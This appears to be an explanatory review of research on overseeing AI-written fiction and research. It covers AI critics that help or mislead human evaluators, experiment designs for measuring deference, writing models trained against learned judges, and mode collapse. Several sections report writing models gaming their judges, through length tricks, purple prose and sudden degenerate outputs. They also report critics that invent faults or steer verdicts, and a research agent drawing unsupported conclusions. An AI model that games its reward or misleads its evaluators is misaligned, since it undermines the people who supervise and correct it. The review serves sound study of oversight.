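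One human-written summary described a story whose narrator finds a co-worker dead. A labeler working alone gave the summary 7 out of 7. Another labeler adopted the model's critique that the two worked at a golf course, not a court, and gave it 5.

### Critiques of code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied critiques of computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers used these rankings to train a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find faults. Planting bugs made the rankings more reliable, because contractors agreed much more often on whether a critique had caught a known bug than on other questions about the critique.

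CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each task. For naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of comparisons.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems more often than people did. Reviewers who edited its critiques did both less often than CriticGPT but more often than people working alone. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone, but not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's.

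In a further test, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a labeler had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer together with the critique, and in 24 per cent of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6 per cent of the answers first rated flawless. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the critiques, since the 24 per cent covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

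### From finding faults to choosing the better text

Preference training needs people to choose between two texts, and both teams had disappointing results when they tried to help with this task. Saunders and colleagues first tried using critiques to help people compare summaries, with the pooled verdict of five people as the reference. Human-written critiques made individual labelers significantly more accurate, but model-written ones brought only a small improvement that could have been due to chance, and the team dropped the experiment.

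McAleese and colleagues gave contractors two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one and couldn't run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't significantly help them. The researchers suspect that the setup put the critic at a disadvantage, because they had sampled many solutions to find pairs that would fool people, while the critic had one attempt at each.

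Critiques also help less with fiction because a story's quality rarely depends on a single fault. A critique helps most when one fault settles the question, as a failed test does for a program. If the critic lists four faults in each of two stories, the reader still has to decide which four matter more.

### Assistance experiments since 2024

Later experiments have looked separately at cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had online workers judge whether sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate. They compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, and focused on the 280 sentences the AI fact-checker was least confident about.

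Unaided workers were right 69.3 per cent of the time, compared with 73.3 per cent for those who saw only search results and quotations from web pages. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not lower it on those the AI had misjudged. When workers also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to about 85 per cent where the AI was right but fell significantly below that of unaided workers where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

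The benefit also disappeared in a later round with the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. Quotations no longer helped, and the version with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy overall.

Two studies found a better balance between the benefit of correct AI advice and the harm of wrong advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of assistance raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly and made no significant difference on the others. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which concerns court rulings against people who fail to respond to a lawsuit, reviewers sometimes followed wrong recommendations, but correct ones helped them more than wrong ones hurt.

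### Stories, manuscripts and essays

No experiment has turned up that tested whether AI-written critiques improve people's judgments of stories or novels, although one may exist. Some of the passages Saunders and colleagues used were short stories, but the labelers judged summaries of them.

Peer review of research papers comes closer, since reviewers assess a long manuscript. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Some reviewers could use language models to understand papers and polish their reviews, while others had to work without them. The two groups gave almost identical average scores (3.31 and 3.32), and the conference accepted about 27 per cent of papers in both.

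This is weak evidence about critiques, because even the permissive rules prohibited asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Many reviewers also broke the rules. In a survey afterwards, 36.5 per cent of those under the permissive rules and 22.5 per cent of those under the ban admitted to a prohibited use. The experiment also couldn't have shown whether the verdicts were right, because nobody knew which papers deserved acceptance.

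Other trials measured how people revised their writing after AI-generated or AI-assisted feedback. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), an AI system commented on reviewers' draft reviews, not on the papers, and 26.6 per cent of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), 11 teaching assistants used AI suggestions when commenting on essays by 354 students. The students made better revisions, but the trial didn't test whether the teaching assistants had become better judges of an essay.

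### Invented faults

Saunders and colleagues' model produced a critique even when the summary was perfect, and a separate score estimated whether the critique was any good. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) found that language models assessing graduate students' writing always reported problems, whereas human assessors sometimes reported none. The paper describes this as an apparent advantage, since models don't get tired. But it is a drawback for someone choosing between two novels, because getting a list of faults for every book doesn't help them tell a good one from a bad one.

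Shorter critiques contain fewer invented faults but miss more real ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by changing how strongly their system favoured long critiques, but they didn't know which setting would give the best training data.

Evaluators can quickly dismiss an invented contradiction in a critique of a novel, because they only have to look up two passages. An invented omission, however, can take as long to disprove as reading the book. For example, a single passage could refute the claim that nothing prepares the reader for the heroine's betrayal, but the evaluator has to find that passage somewhere in 300 pages. A second model could search for counterexamples, and the evaluator would then have two short claims to compare.

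### Critiques that steer the evaluator

An AI critic can influence the verdict through which faults it mentions, even if it invents none. It might list three faults in a spare story and only one in an ornate story that has just as many. Readers who checked all four criticisms would find them accurate and might still choose the wrong story.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how far suggestions can move people on a subjective task. In the study, 410 annotators assigned themes to short excerpts from community conversations, with five people per excerpt. Without help, a majority of the five chose about 40 per cent of the labels GPT-4 had proposed. When annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions first, the figure was between 81 and 87 per cent. With the suggestions, annotators were no faster but felt more confident.

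The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose also rose, from 8 to as much as 38 per cent. This suggests that kappa could be misleading in experiments with fiction. If every reader sees the same critique, agreement can rise merely because they all follow it, and an experimenter might mistake this for better judgment. Giving each reader a different critique of the same story would reduce the problem.

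Evidence from peer review is mixed on whether AI assistance raises scores. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis in which AI-assisted reviews scored papers about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers. But reviewers who use AI may be more generous anyway, and the randomized comparison by Kim and colleagues found no such difference under its narrower rules.

### Evaluators who stop reading

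An assistant for novels is supposed to save reading, so not every skipped page is a failure. The danger is that a list of faults looks complete, so readers may overlook faults they would have found without it. In McAleese and colleagues' study, reviewers who received a critique often kept or deleted its comments but less often added their own.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the usual situation as having an AI system that is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Someone who has found the first nine reports accurate has a good reason to skip checking the tenth. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators kept paying attention when they had suggestions, failing simple comprehension questions no more often than they did without them. But their excerpts averaged under 600 characters, so skipping the reading would have saved them little time.

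Unaided evaluators may not read everything carefully either. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the organizers had inserted into a paper.

To measure whether a critique makes readers search less for errors themselves, an experimenter can plant two errors in a novel and give some readers a critique that mentions only one. The critique has reduced their searching if they find the other error less often than unaided readers do. This method doesn't require agreement about the novel's quality.

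### A complete sandwiching experiment

In a complete experiment, lay readers judge pairs of texts first without critiques and then with them, while experts judge the same pairs independently. Bowman and colleagues do not allow help from the experts. This rule also applies to the critic, which must not learn from the experts' verdicts or comments.

Suppose unaided lay readers choose the AI text 57 per cent of the time and experts 27 per cent, as in the blind comparison of prompted models with trained writers. With critiques, the lay readers choose it 42 per cent of the time. (The last figure is invented.) The performance gap recovered is

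(57 − 42) / (57 − 27) = 15 / 30 = 0.5,

so the critiques have closed half the gap. Detecting a shift of this size with 80 per cent probability would take about 170 independent judgments in each of two separate groups, and more if many readers judge the same pairs.

Besides comparing averages, the experimenter should count the pairs on which a reader and an expert make the same choice. A reader who chose the AI text at random on 27 per cent of pairs would close the whole gap in averages, yet she would agree with an expert on only 61 per cent of pairs (0.27² + 0.73²), compared with about 77 per cent for two experts.

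That count can also be misleading, because the experts chose the human text 73 per cent of the time. A lay reader who always chose the human text would agree with them on 73 per cent of pairs, almost as often as another expert would. A critique that made the AI text recognizable, for example by calling its phrasing machine-like, could therefore produce high agreement without teaching her anything about prose. Some pairs should consist of two AI texts or two human texts to control for this.

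Experiments that use pairs of short passages test only for evaluators' lack of skill. To test for lack of time as well, the researchers could give one group of lay readers an hour with a novel and its critique, give another group an hour with the novel alone, and let a third group read the whole book without a critique. Three experts reading ten novels would need about 180 hours, which is feasible for a single experiment.

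### Judgment or deference

If the aided readers agree with the experts more often, they may have reread the passages and seen what the experts saw, or they may have assumed the critic knew better. In the second case, the method would fail whenever the critic was wrong.

Bad critiques serve as the control that separates these explanations. For each pair of texts on which the experts agree, the same model writes two equally long and confident critiques, one favouring the experts' choice and one favouring the other text. Independent experts confirm that the points in the first are sound and those in the second are false or trivial. Each reader sees one of the two without knowing which kind it is.

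For example, unaided readers might agree with the experts on 50 per cent of these pairs, and sound critiques might raise this to 65 per cent. If bad critiques lowered it to 35 per cent, readers would be following whichever critique they got, and the improvement would come from deference. If bad critiques left it at 48 per cent, readers would mostly be telling good arguments from bad ones. Jain and colleagues made a similar comparison by splitting their results according to whether the AI was right, but they had to rely on the mistakes it happened to make.

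Some of the bad critiques should contain factual errors, such as claiming a contradiction that isn't in the text. On questions of taste, a reader who accepts a point that experts consider trivial may just have different priorities. It would help to ask her which text she prefers and which one she thinks an expert would choose. If sound critiques change only the second answer, she has learned the experts' standards without adopting them.

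Another group should judge each pair twice without any critique, because a second look might itself account for some of the fall from 57 to 42 per cent. *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (Sathya, Huang and Cheng, 2026), a study of AI-generated stories with 115 readers, found that readers' ratings and how far they agreed with each other both changed substantially when they were asked to reflect.

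Finally, the researchers could remove the critiques and give everyone new pairs. Readers who had learned to notice a redundant last sentence should still notice it, while those who had only followed the critic should return to their earlier choices. The researchers would also need the group that judged twice without critiques here, because Jain and colleagues' workers became more accurate over time even without assistance.

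## Training experiments: a writing model against a learned judge

Expert judgments remain scarce even when critiques make them easier to reach. Developers can get by with fewer of them by training a judge model to imitate the expert and then training the writing model against that judge. The writing model eventually over-optimizes for the judge's scores, so the expert has to keep correcting the judge. Whether the method is affordable depends on how much the expert has to read to do this.

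Ye and Benton measured this on two tasks. In the first, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word stories on topics of one to five words. Claude Opus 4.1, acting as the expert, wrote a detailed critique of each story and then scored it from 0 to 100. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. On both tasks, the judge began as a copy of the writing model.

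### The gap between a weak judge and the expert

The researchers first trained each writing model directly on the expert's scores, which would be far too expensive with a human expert. The average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. These gains are the full performance gap, and a cheaper method recovers some share of it.

Training against the uncorrected judge recovered 8 per cent of the gap for stories, or about 3 points, and 39 per cent for research plans, or about 7 points. Both figures make the judge look better than it is, because the researchers used the expert to find where the real score began to fall and took the version of the model from just before that point. The difference between the two tasks may come from the models, since Haiku is a much stronger judge than Qwen3-8B.

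The upper end of the scale depends partly on when the researchers chose to stop direct training. They ended the run by hand because the writing model's outputs became too alike when training continued for too long. A recovery of 100 per cent therefore means matching the expert-trained model at that stopping point.

### Optimize, stop, ask, update

The cheaper methods repeat a loop in which the writing model trains against the judge, the expert assesses some of the new texts, and the judge learns from those assessments. The version with rubrics changes only the judge's instructions. For stories it works as follows:

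1. The expert model assesses a sample of new stories in writing.
2. A strong model compares ten of these assessments with the weak judge's own and writes a rubric to bring the judge closer to the expert. It does this 20 times.
3. The researchers try every rubric on 800 stories that the expert has scored and keep the three that agree best with the expert.
4. The writing model trains for 50 steps against the average score from those rubrics.
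5. The expert scores 100 fresh stories. If its average has dropped clearly, the loop returns to the first step, and otherwise training continues.

Most of the expert's work goes into choosing rubrics and watching for over-optimization. Writing a rubric takes only ten examples.

The other main version fine-tunes the judge to reproduce the expert's complete assessments, including the reasoning, and updates it at fixed intervals.

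| How the judge learned from the expert | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Fine-tuning, starting with 3,000 assessments | about 80% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, starting with 20,000 (stories) or 6,000 (plans) | 100% | 100% |

Rubrics helped with stories but did no better than the uncorrected judge on research plans. Nearly all of their benefit came in the first round. After that, the judge gave almost every story close to full marks, and new rubrics did little to restore the differences between scores. Showing the judge a few complete assessments as examples mostly failed. The exception was giving each story prompt its own examples, which recovered about 35 per cent for stories and nothing for plans. Choosing the stories on which the judge and expert disagreed most, instead of a random sample,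 didn't improve the judge.

Fine-tuning on too few assessments made the judge worse at first, so the method needs a large initial batch. Even so, reaching 80 per cent recovery on stories took up to 20 times fewer assessments than direct training. By the paper's ratios, direct training used roughly 150,000 assessments, and the fine-tuning that needed the fewest used about 7,500. At four minutes a story, a human expert would need 10,000 hours to provide the assessments for direct training and 500 hours for fine-tuning. If the expert assessed novels that take six hours each, 7,500 assessments would take more than twenty working years.

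### What the written feedback adds

In one variation, the expert supplied criticism but no scores. The judge read the expert's critique of a story while writing its own assessment. The researchers discarded assessments that mentioned the critique and trained the judge on the rest, so that it would reach similar conclusions without the critique. This also recovered about 80 per cent of the gap. If this works with human experts, an editor could write comments as she normally does, without deciding whether a story deserves 62 or 66.

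A judge trained only to predict the expert's scores, without the expert's criticism, did much worse. It learned from as many stories as the most expensive fine-tuning used, but the writing model over-optimized against it within 200 steps in every round. The judge with full feedback also writes out its reasoning before it scores a story, while the scores-only judge produces a number immediately, so the weaker result could come from the missing criticism, the missing reasoning or both.

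### Why agreement predicts progress

Ye and Benton also wanted to know how useful a judge would be before training a model against it. They measured the correlation between the judge's and the expert's relative scores. A relative score, or advantage, is a story's score minus the average for stories on the same prompt. Only these differences matter in training, so a judge that scores every story ten points too high does no harm.

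Let *A* be the judge's relative score for a story and *B* the expert's. A small training step changes the story's probability from *p* to roughly p(1 + ηA), where η is the size of the step. Stories that the judge scores above average become more likely and the others less likely. The expert's average score then changes by the sum of each story's change in probability, pηA, times the expert's score for it. Because the values of *A* average zero, subtracting the expert's own average from every score leaves the sum unchanged. That gives

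change in the expert's average ≈ η × average of (A × B).

The average on the right is the correlation between *A* and *B* multiplied by their two standard deviations. A positive correlation therefore predicts improvement.

Suppose four equally likely stories get 60, 70, 80 and 90 from the judge and 50, 40, 60 and 70 from the expert. Relative to their averages, the judge's scores are −15, −5, 5 and 15, and the expert's are −5, −15, 5 and 15. The products of these relative scores average 100, and their correlation is 0.8. With η = 0.01, the stories' probabilities move from 25 per cent each to 21.25, 23.75, 26.25 and 28.75 per cent. The expert's average score rises from 55 to 56, as the formula predicts, even though the judge ranked the two weakest stories in the wrong order.

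### Why agreement decays

The correlation between the judge's and the expert's scores fell during training in these experiments, and it fell faster with judges that were easier to exploit. One reason is that training reduces the differences between stories that the judge and the expert agree on. Suppose both add a point for each unit of coherence, but for each unit of showiness the judge adds a point and the expert takes off half a point. At the start, coherence has a standard deviation of 2 and showiness has a standard deviation of 1. If the two are independent, the correlation between the scores is 0.76. Training then makes nearly all the stories coherent, which shrinks the standard deviation of coherence to 0.5. Most of the remaining differences are in showiness, so the correlation drops to −0.32, and training against the same judge has begun to lower the expert's score.

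The judge also has to score kinds of stories it wasn't trained on. To test the effect of this, the researchers restarted the writing model's training from scratch with judges from different rounds of fine-tuning. The first judge had been trained only on the untrained model's stories. All the judges agreed with the expert about equally well on early stories, but after several hundred steps the later judges agreed better, and only they led to full recovery.

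The formula is too optimistic: it predicted gains in the large majority of cases, including many where the expert's score was falling. Its derivation assumes small steps and treats each story's probability as separate, while a real weight update changes the probabilities of many stories at once. The researchers suspect that sudden failures also contribute. In one run, the stories abruptly grew very long and switched languages, and the expert's score collapsed. The correlation is more useful for choosing between judges of the same type than for deciding when it is safe to continue training. Measuring it cleanly takes about a thousand expert assessments.

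The study's main limitation is that its expert, Opus, is a model. Opus's scores for the same story vary by 4 to 5 points, but it applies the same instructions to thousands of stories. A panel of human experts who often disagree would give the judge a less consistent target. Because Opus and the judge are both language models, they may also share blind spots. A gain of 39 points on Opus's scale needn't mean that readers would enjoy the stories more. Each method had only one or two runs, which is enough to distinguish 8 per cent from 80 but not 35 from 39.

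### Rewards learned from edits

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* trains a reward model on experts' edits. An edit shows what to change, whereas a choice between two drafts doesn't show how to improve either, and both may be bad. The data consist of 1,282 AI-written paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, each paired with a trained writer's revision and quality scores for both versions. The reward model learns to prefer the revised version and to predict the scores.

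The best of these reward models averaged 74 per cent accuracy over five collections of writing comparisons. OpenAI's o3, the strongest general-purpose model in the test, averaged 64 per cent without special training. But the whole lead comes from two of the collections. One compares human texts with AI texts. The experts favoured the human texts, and the AI detector Pangram scored 100 per cent without assessing quality. The other comes from the same set of edited paragraphs as the training data. On the remaining three collections, o3 averaged 71 per cent and the reward model 66 per cent.

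A more practical test used the reward model to choose between revisions. For each of 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, a language model produced 20 edited versions. Nine professional writers then ranked the original draft, a random edit and the edit with the highest reward. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, so most of the improvement came from the selection. The writers' preferences matched the reward model's scores 66 per cent of the time, and 72 per cent when the scores differed by more than a point.

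Picking the best of 20 puts little optimization pressure on a reward model, and this study did not train a writing model against it. Such training might remove the clichés that the editors removed. It might also teach the writing model to avoid the marks of AI authorship while leaving its stories as dull as before, since the reward model can almost perfectly distinguish human from AI writing.

### Rubrics as rewards for fiction

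A developer can have a strong general-purpose model score stories against a detailed rubric instead of using a learned reward model. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B this way for just under $500. Gemini 3 Flash scored every story on six merits, such as character depth and voice, and subtracted points for ten kinds of fault, such as predictable plots and mechanical errors. The prompts came from 1,388 published short stories of up to 4,000 words.

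The training algorithm compares stories on the same prompt, and the model learns nothing when they all score alike, which happens more often as training goes on. The researchers therefore added the published story to each group of five generated ones. The published story usually scored higher, which gave the model a better example to learn from.

GPT-5.4, which took no part in the training, scored the stories with the same rubric. Training raised the model's average score from 18.5 to 52.1, compared with 68.7 for the published stories. When the model was trained without the published stories, it reached 49.7. The gap between the two versions was larger on stories of 8,000 to 12,000 words, two to three times the length of the longest in training. There, the model scored 44.1 when trained with the published stories and 37.7 without them, though each figure comes from a single run.

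The researchers had to revise the reward along the way, and they could fix each problem only after someone noticed it. Short stories scored too high because the judge had fewer sentences in which to find faults, so the researchers reduced the reward for stories well below the requested length. Models trained towards the listed merits also produced purple prose, so the researchers added a penalty for overwrought language to the rubric.

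The penalty only partly worked. Two people compared texts without knowing which model had written them, and still found the trained model's language heavy, full of jargon and over-insistent. One complained that many of a story's puns felt "try hard". But they preferred the trained model to the original in 67.5 per cent of comparisons (95 per cent interval 55 to 80). Some of their prompts weren't for stories, including one for background on a supermarket's software.

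The trained model won 51 per cent of the human comparisons against the larger Qwen3.5-27B. Gemini 3 Flash's judgments on a separate set of story prompts imply a much higher win rate over Qwen, about 68 per cent on the usual Elo scale. Rajendhran and colleagues argue that Gemini wasn't biased towards its own writing, because it ranked its own stories below the trained model's. That doesn't address the more obvious concern that the model was trained throughout to write stories that Gemini would rate highly.

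A single rubric for every story may suit some prompts badly. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a separate rubric for each request. The model proposes 15 to 20 criteria, merges them into five to eight so that near-duplicates don't count the same quality twice, and describes what earns each score. The writing model receives the rubric before it starts, and a judge model then uses the same rubric to assign the reward.

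Most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. On the literature and art part of a writing benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.64. Ordinary fine-tuning on good examples brought it to 0.66, fine-tuning with these rubrics to 0.77, and reinforcement learning to 0.84. When the rubric came from a single request instead of the three steps, fine-tuning reached only 0.65.

Four human experts confirmed the improvement across all types of writing, and the average score they gave rose from 0.546 to 0.708. They used the same criteria as the judge models, so their agreement suggests that the models applied the criteria sensibly, but it doesn't test for qualities that the criteria leave out.

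### Loss of variety

Half of the 20,000 stories produced for *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) contain a lighthouse. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was told only to write a story, it produced one featuring Elias, who had kept a lighthouse at the edge of the world for forty years. A reader who sees only one such story has no reason to mark it down. But if lighthouses appear independently in half of a model's stories, someone who reads five has an 81 per cent chance of seeing at least two with a lighthouse.

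Mode collapse is the name for this narrowing, in which a model's outputs crowd into a small part of the range it could produce. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that no measure of single outputs can detect it, because the collapsed outputs really are good by that measure. The reason lies in how training adds up the reward. If a model writes story *y* with probability p(y) and the judge gives it R(y), training tries to raise

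Σ p(y) × R(y).

This sum counts each story's score separately, so a model that writes the same 90-point story a hundred times scores higher than one that writes a hundred different 88-point stories. The best possible model by this standard writes only the highest-scoring story. Improving the judge doesn't help. In Ye and Benton's experiments, even training directly on the expert's scores led to collapse. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which slows the narrowing, but the story experiment didn't use one.

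Human raters can add to the problem. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites one study that attributes it to annotators' preference for familiar text, and another that traces the recurring names, settings and professions in AI stories to preference data rather than pretraining data. A reward model trained on such annotators' choices would pass their preference on to the writing model.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow a model's stories. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed related models through their stages of training. One model went straight to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and kept nearly all of its variety on story prompts. But its stories won only about half their comparisons, presumably because nothing in its training rewarded good fiction. Creative writing had the sharpest conflict between quality and variety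 of the tasks studied.

How much variety remains after training depends on how researchers measure it. The same paper finds that trained models still write logically distinct stories even as the stories become more similar in meaning. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey, reports that stories with different wording often share plot elements, and that separately trained models produce similar stories. A check for repeated phrases would miss both kinds of similarity.

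The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* that developers neglect variety because their benchmarks consider each sample in isolation. The essay proposes automatic alternatives. In one, a model expands a summary into a story, summarizes the story, expands the new summary, and so on. The sooner two consecutive stories match, the less inventive the model is judged to be. Another gives the model a random object or name each time, then uses embeddings, which represent similar texts as nearby points, to measure how widely the stories vary.

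A reward for variety alone is easy to game, since random words are very varied. A usable reward would need to set a minimum standard for each story and separately score the variety of the group. A human overseer also has to judge the stories both individually and as a group. Reading ten short stories from one model takes forty minutes, but reading ten novels takes sixty hours, so an overseer who spot-checks single novels could go years without noticing that a model always writes the same book.

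### Showy prose

Critics often complain that AI fiction is overwritten. In the 2025 post *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, the blogger nostalgebraist described stories by DeepSeek's R1 as crammed with "eyeball kicks", flashy phrases that immediately catch the reader's attention. An experimental OpenAI model for fiction also produced such phrases, including "emotions dyed and draped over sentences". These phrases often join something abstract to something solid, as when a character's laughter spills onto the floorboards like liquid amber.

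Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* offers an explanation. Raters with little training see a striking phrase, find it literary and reward it before they notice that it means little. The model learns a few such simple tricks and uses them everywhere. The essay concedes that many of the phrases aren't bad and are annoying mainly because they are repeated. It assumes rather than shows that both models learned from such raters, so its explanation is a plausible guess.

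Gwern makes a similar charge in *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, arguing that preference training spoils models that could write much better and comparing chatbot prose to a metronome of punchy lines and antitheses. The essay relies mostly on Gwern's personal judgment, including a liking for samples Gwern generated with GPT-3 in 2020. The blind comparison by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon gives the argument some support, since a model that experts usually rejected did far better after training on authors' complete works. That result shows that another kind of training can improve the prose, but not that preference training had damaged it.

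The purple prose in Rajendhran and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that training against a judge can cause the fault. The judge there was a language model with a long rubric, which suggests that the fault can arise without careless human raters. Heilig found that such judges can give high marks to ornate phrases that don't make sense.

A judge that scores one story at a time can penalize an eyeball kick in every third sentence, as the rubric's new penalty was meant to do, but it can't detect that a simile also appeared in the model's last forty stories. The critic Coagulopath reports recognizing R1's style on sight after about ten samples. Researchers could measure how much readers tire of a model's style by giving people ten of its stories in random order and comparing their ratings of the first and the tenth.

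## Comparisons with research and agent work: which lessons carry over

The experiments on fiction suggest four lessons about supervising AI systems:

- Checking a work part by part misses faults in the whole.
- Evaluators without training reward fluent writing.
- Rubrics help until a model learns to exploit them.
- Written feedback teaches more than scores do.

These lessons matter for safety only if they also hold for research and for agent work, in which an AI system takes a long series of actions with tools. Ye and Benton trained models on both stories and research plans, but most of the other evidence comes from studies that did not involve fiction. Those studies use different tasks, evaluators and measures, so a similar result may have a different cause.

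### How far experts agree about research

Fiction would be a poor stand-in for research if experts judged research much more consistently. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested how consistently its reviewers judge papers by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the 2014 committees made different decisions on 43 of 166 papers (26 per cent). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 committees did so on 203 of 882 papers (23 per cent).

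Those percentages sound low, but the conference rejects most papers. Two committees that accepted papers at random, at the 2021 rate, would have disagreed on only 35 per cent. Kappa is therefore

1 − 0.230 / 0.351 = 0.34.

One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. In Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's study, trained writers comparing human prose with prompted AI prose agreed with a kappa of 0.41. Each writer judged alone, whereas a committee pools at least three reviews.

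In 2021, the committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.575 before the reviewers discussed the papers. With three reviewers per committee, the Spearman–Brown formula implies a reliability of 0.31 for a single reviewer. That is about the same as the best figure for one crowd worker rating short stories, and well below the 0.57 for one professional writer rating students' stories.

Cortes and Lawrence's own model gives a higher figure for 2014. It splits each score into three parts:

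score = shared quality + reviewer's general strictness + reviewer's personal opinion.

The variances of the three parts are 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After a correction for strictness, about half of the remaining variation is personal opinion, so one reviewer would have a reliability of 0.50, and the average scores of two groups of three reviewers would correlate at 0.75. The two committees' scores actually correlated at 0.55, which implies a reliability of only 0.29 for one reviewer. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced one another, in which case some of the variance assigned to shared quality in the model was shared only within a committee.

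Lack of time can't explain all of this disagreement. Beygelzimer and colleagues also cite a survey in which co-authors ranked their joint papers and disagreed roughly a third of the time about which was better.

Reviewers were better at recognizing weak papers than at picking out excellent ones. In 2021 the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentation but agreed on only three, compared with about one expected by chance. Among papers accepted in 2014, review scores had almost no correlation with later citations (0.05). Rejected papers with higher scores did tend to get more citations. This evidence is limited because citations measure influence, which isn't quite quality, and the accepted papers covered a narrow range of scores. Still, the pattern resembles the one in fiction, where faults are easier to prove than merits.

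### The cost of a verdict

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* treats supervision as a trade-off between quality and cost. A supervisor has to oversee many actions, so the budget for each is limited, and that budget determines how subtle a fault the supervisor can catch. Shlegeris thinks people could understand almost any single action of an early powerful system if they spent the whole project's money on it. The danger is actions that are too subtle for the budget they actually get.

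Research evaluation already faces a shortage of expert grading time. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. An expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, while a judge model did it for about $66. At 20 hours each, grading all 646 runs by hand would have taken one person more than six years of full-time work. A method that reduces the expert time needed to judge novels would address the same shortage.

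Shlegeris also distinguishes throughput, the number of verdicts a supervisor can produce, from latency, the time until a verdict arrives. Fiction tests throughput well but latency poorly, because a finished novel can sit for a week before anyone reads it, whereas an agent about to change a company's database must either stop working until someone approves or go ahead without approval.

### Working parts and faulty wholes

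Starace and colleagues made grading manageable by splitting each replication into a tree of requirements. The smallest ones, 8,316 in all, are pass-or-fail questions that an expert could answer in under 15 minutes. A larger requirement's score is the weighted average of its parts' scores, on the assumption that meeting all the parts means meeting the whole. Such a tree is easier to write for a replication than for a novel or a new research project, because the published paper already specifies the result. Even so, each tree took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors.

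A cheaper version of the test grades whether the source code looks right without running it. OpenAI's o1 scored 43 per cent on this version and 24 per cent on the full one, and its scores on the two correlated at 0.48. Code that looks correct piece by piece can still produce different results or fail to run.

Original research is a closer comparison to writing a novel. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its use of the model and separate credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the submissions then graded the results as they would for a conference.

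The agents completed the engineering. They repaired faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. But the researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals to detect a change in its input data. When none worked, it concluded that the model's internals contained no useful signal. Someone who checked each experiment separately could have approved them all and missed that they didn't support the conclusion.

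A second AI agent, which saw only the finished paper, did object that six failed statistics could not establish such a general claim. But its review mixed this objection with many minor ones, and the agent doing the research gave them all similar weight. Reading the whole paper was enough to find the fault, but the research agent still had to recognize that it was decisive. A reader with a list of four faults in a novel has the same difficulty judging which are decisive.

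The evidence is limited to two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but they didn't have access to Anthropic's strongest models.

### Fluent writing

Lay readers preferred prompted AI prose that trained writers rejected, possibly because it was easier to process. If the same happened with research, non-specialists could favor a well-written paper despite a fatal flaw. None of these studies of research gave the same papers to specialists and non-specialists to test this.

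The papers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment couldn't have fooled anyone this way, because their prose was too hard to follow. One grader called it "dense and heavily hedged", even after the researchers had asked the agents to make it more accessible. The result shows that experts can reject bad research when it is also badly written, but we still don't know how many non-experts would accept bad research that was easy to read.

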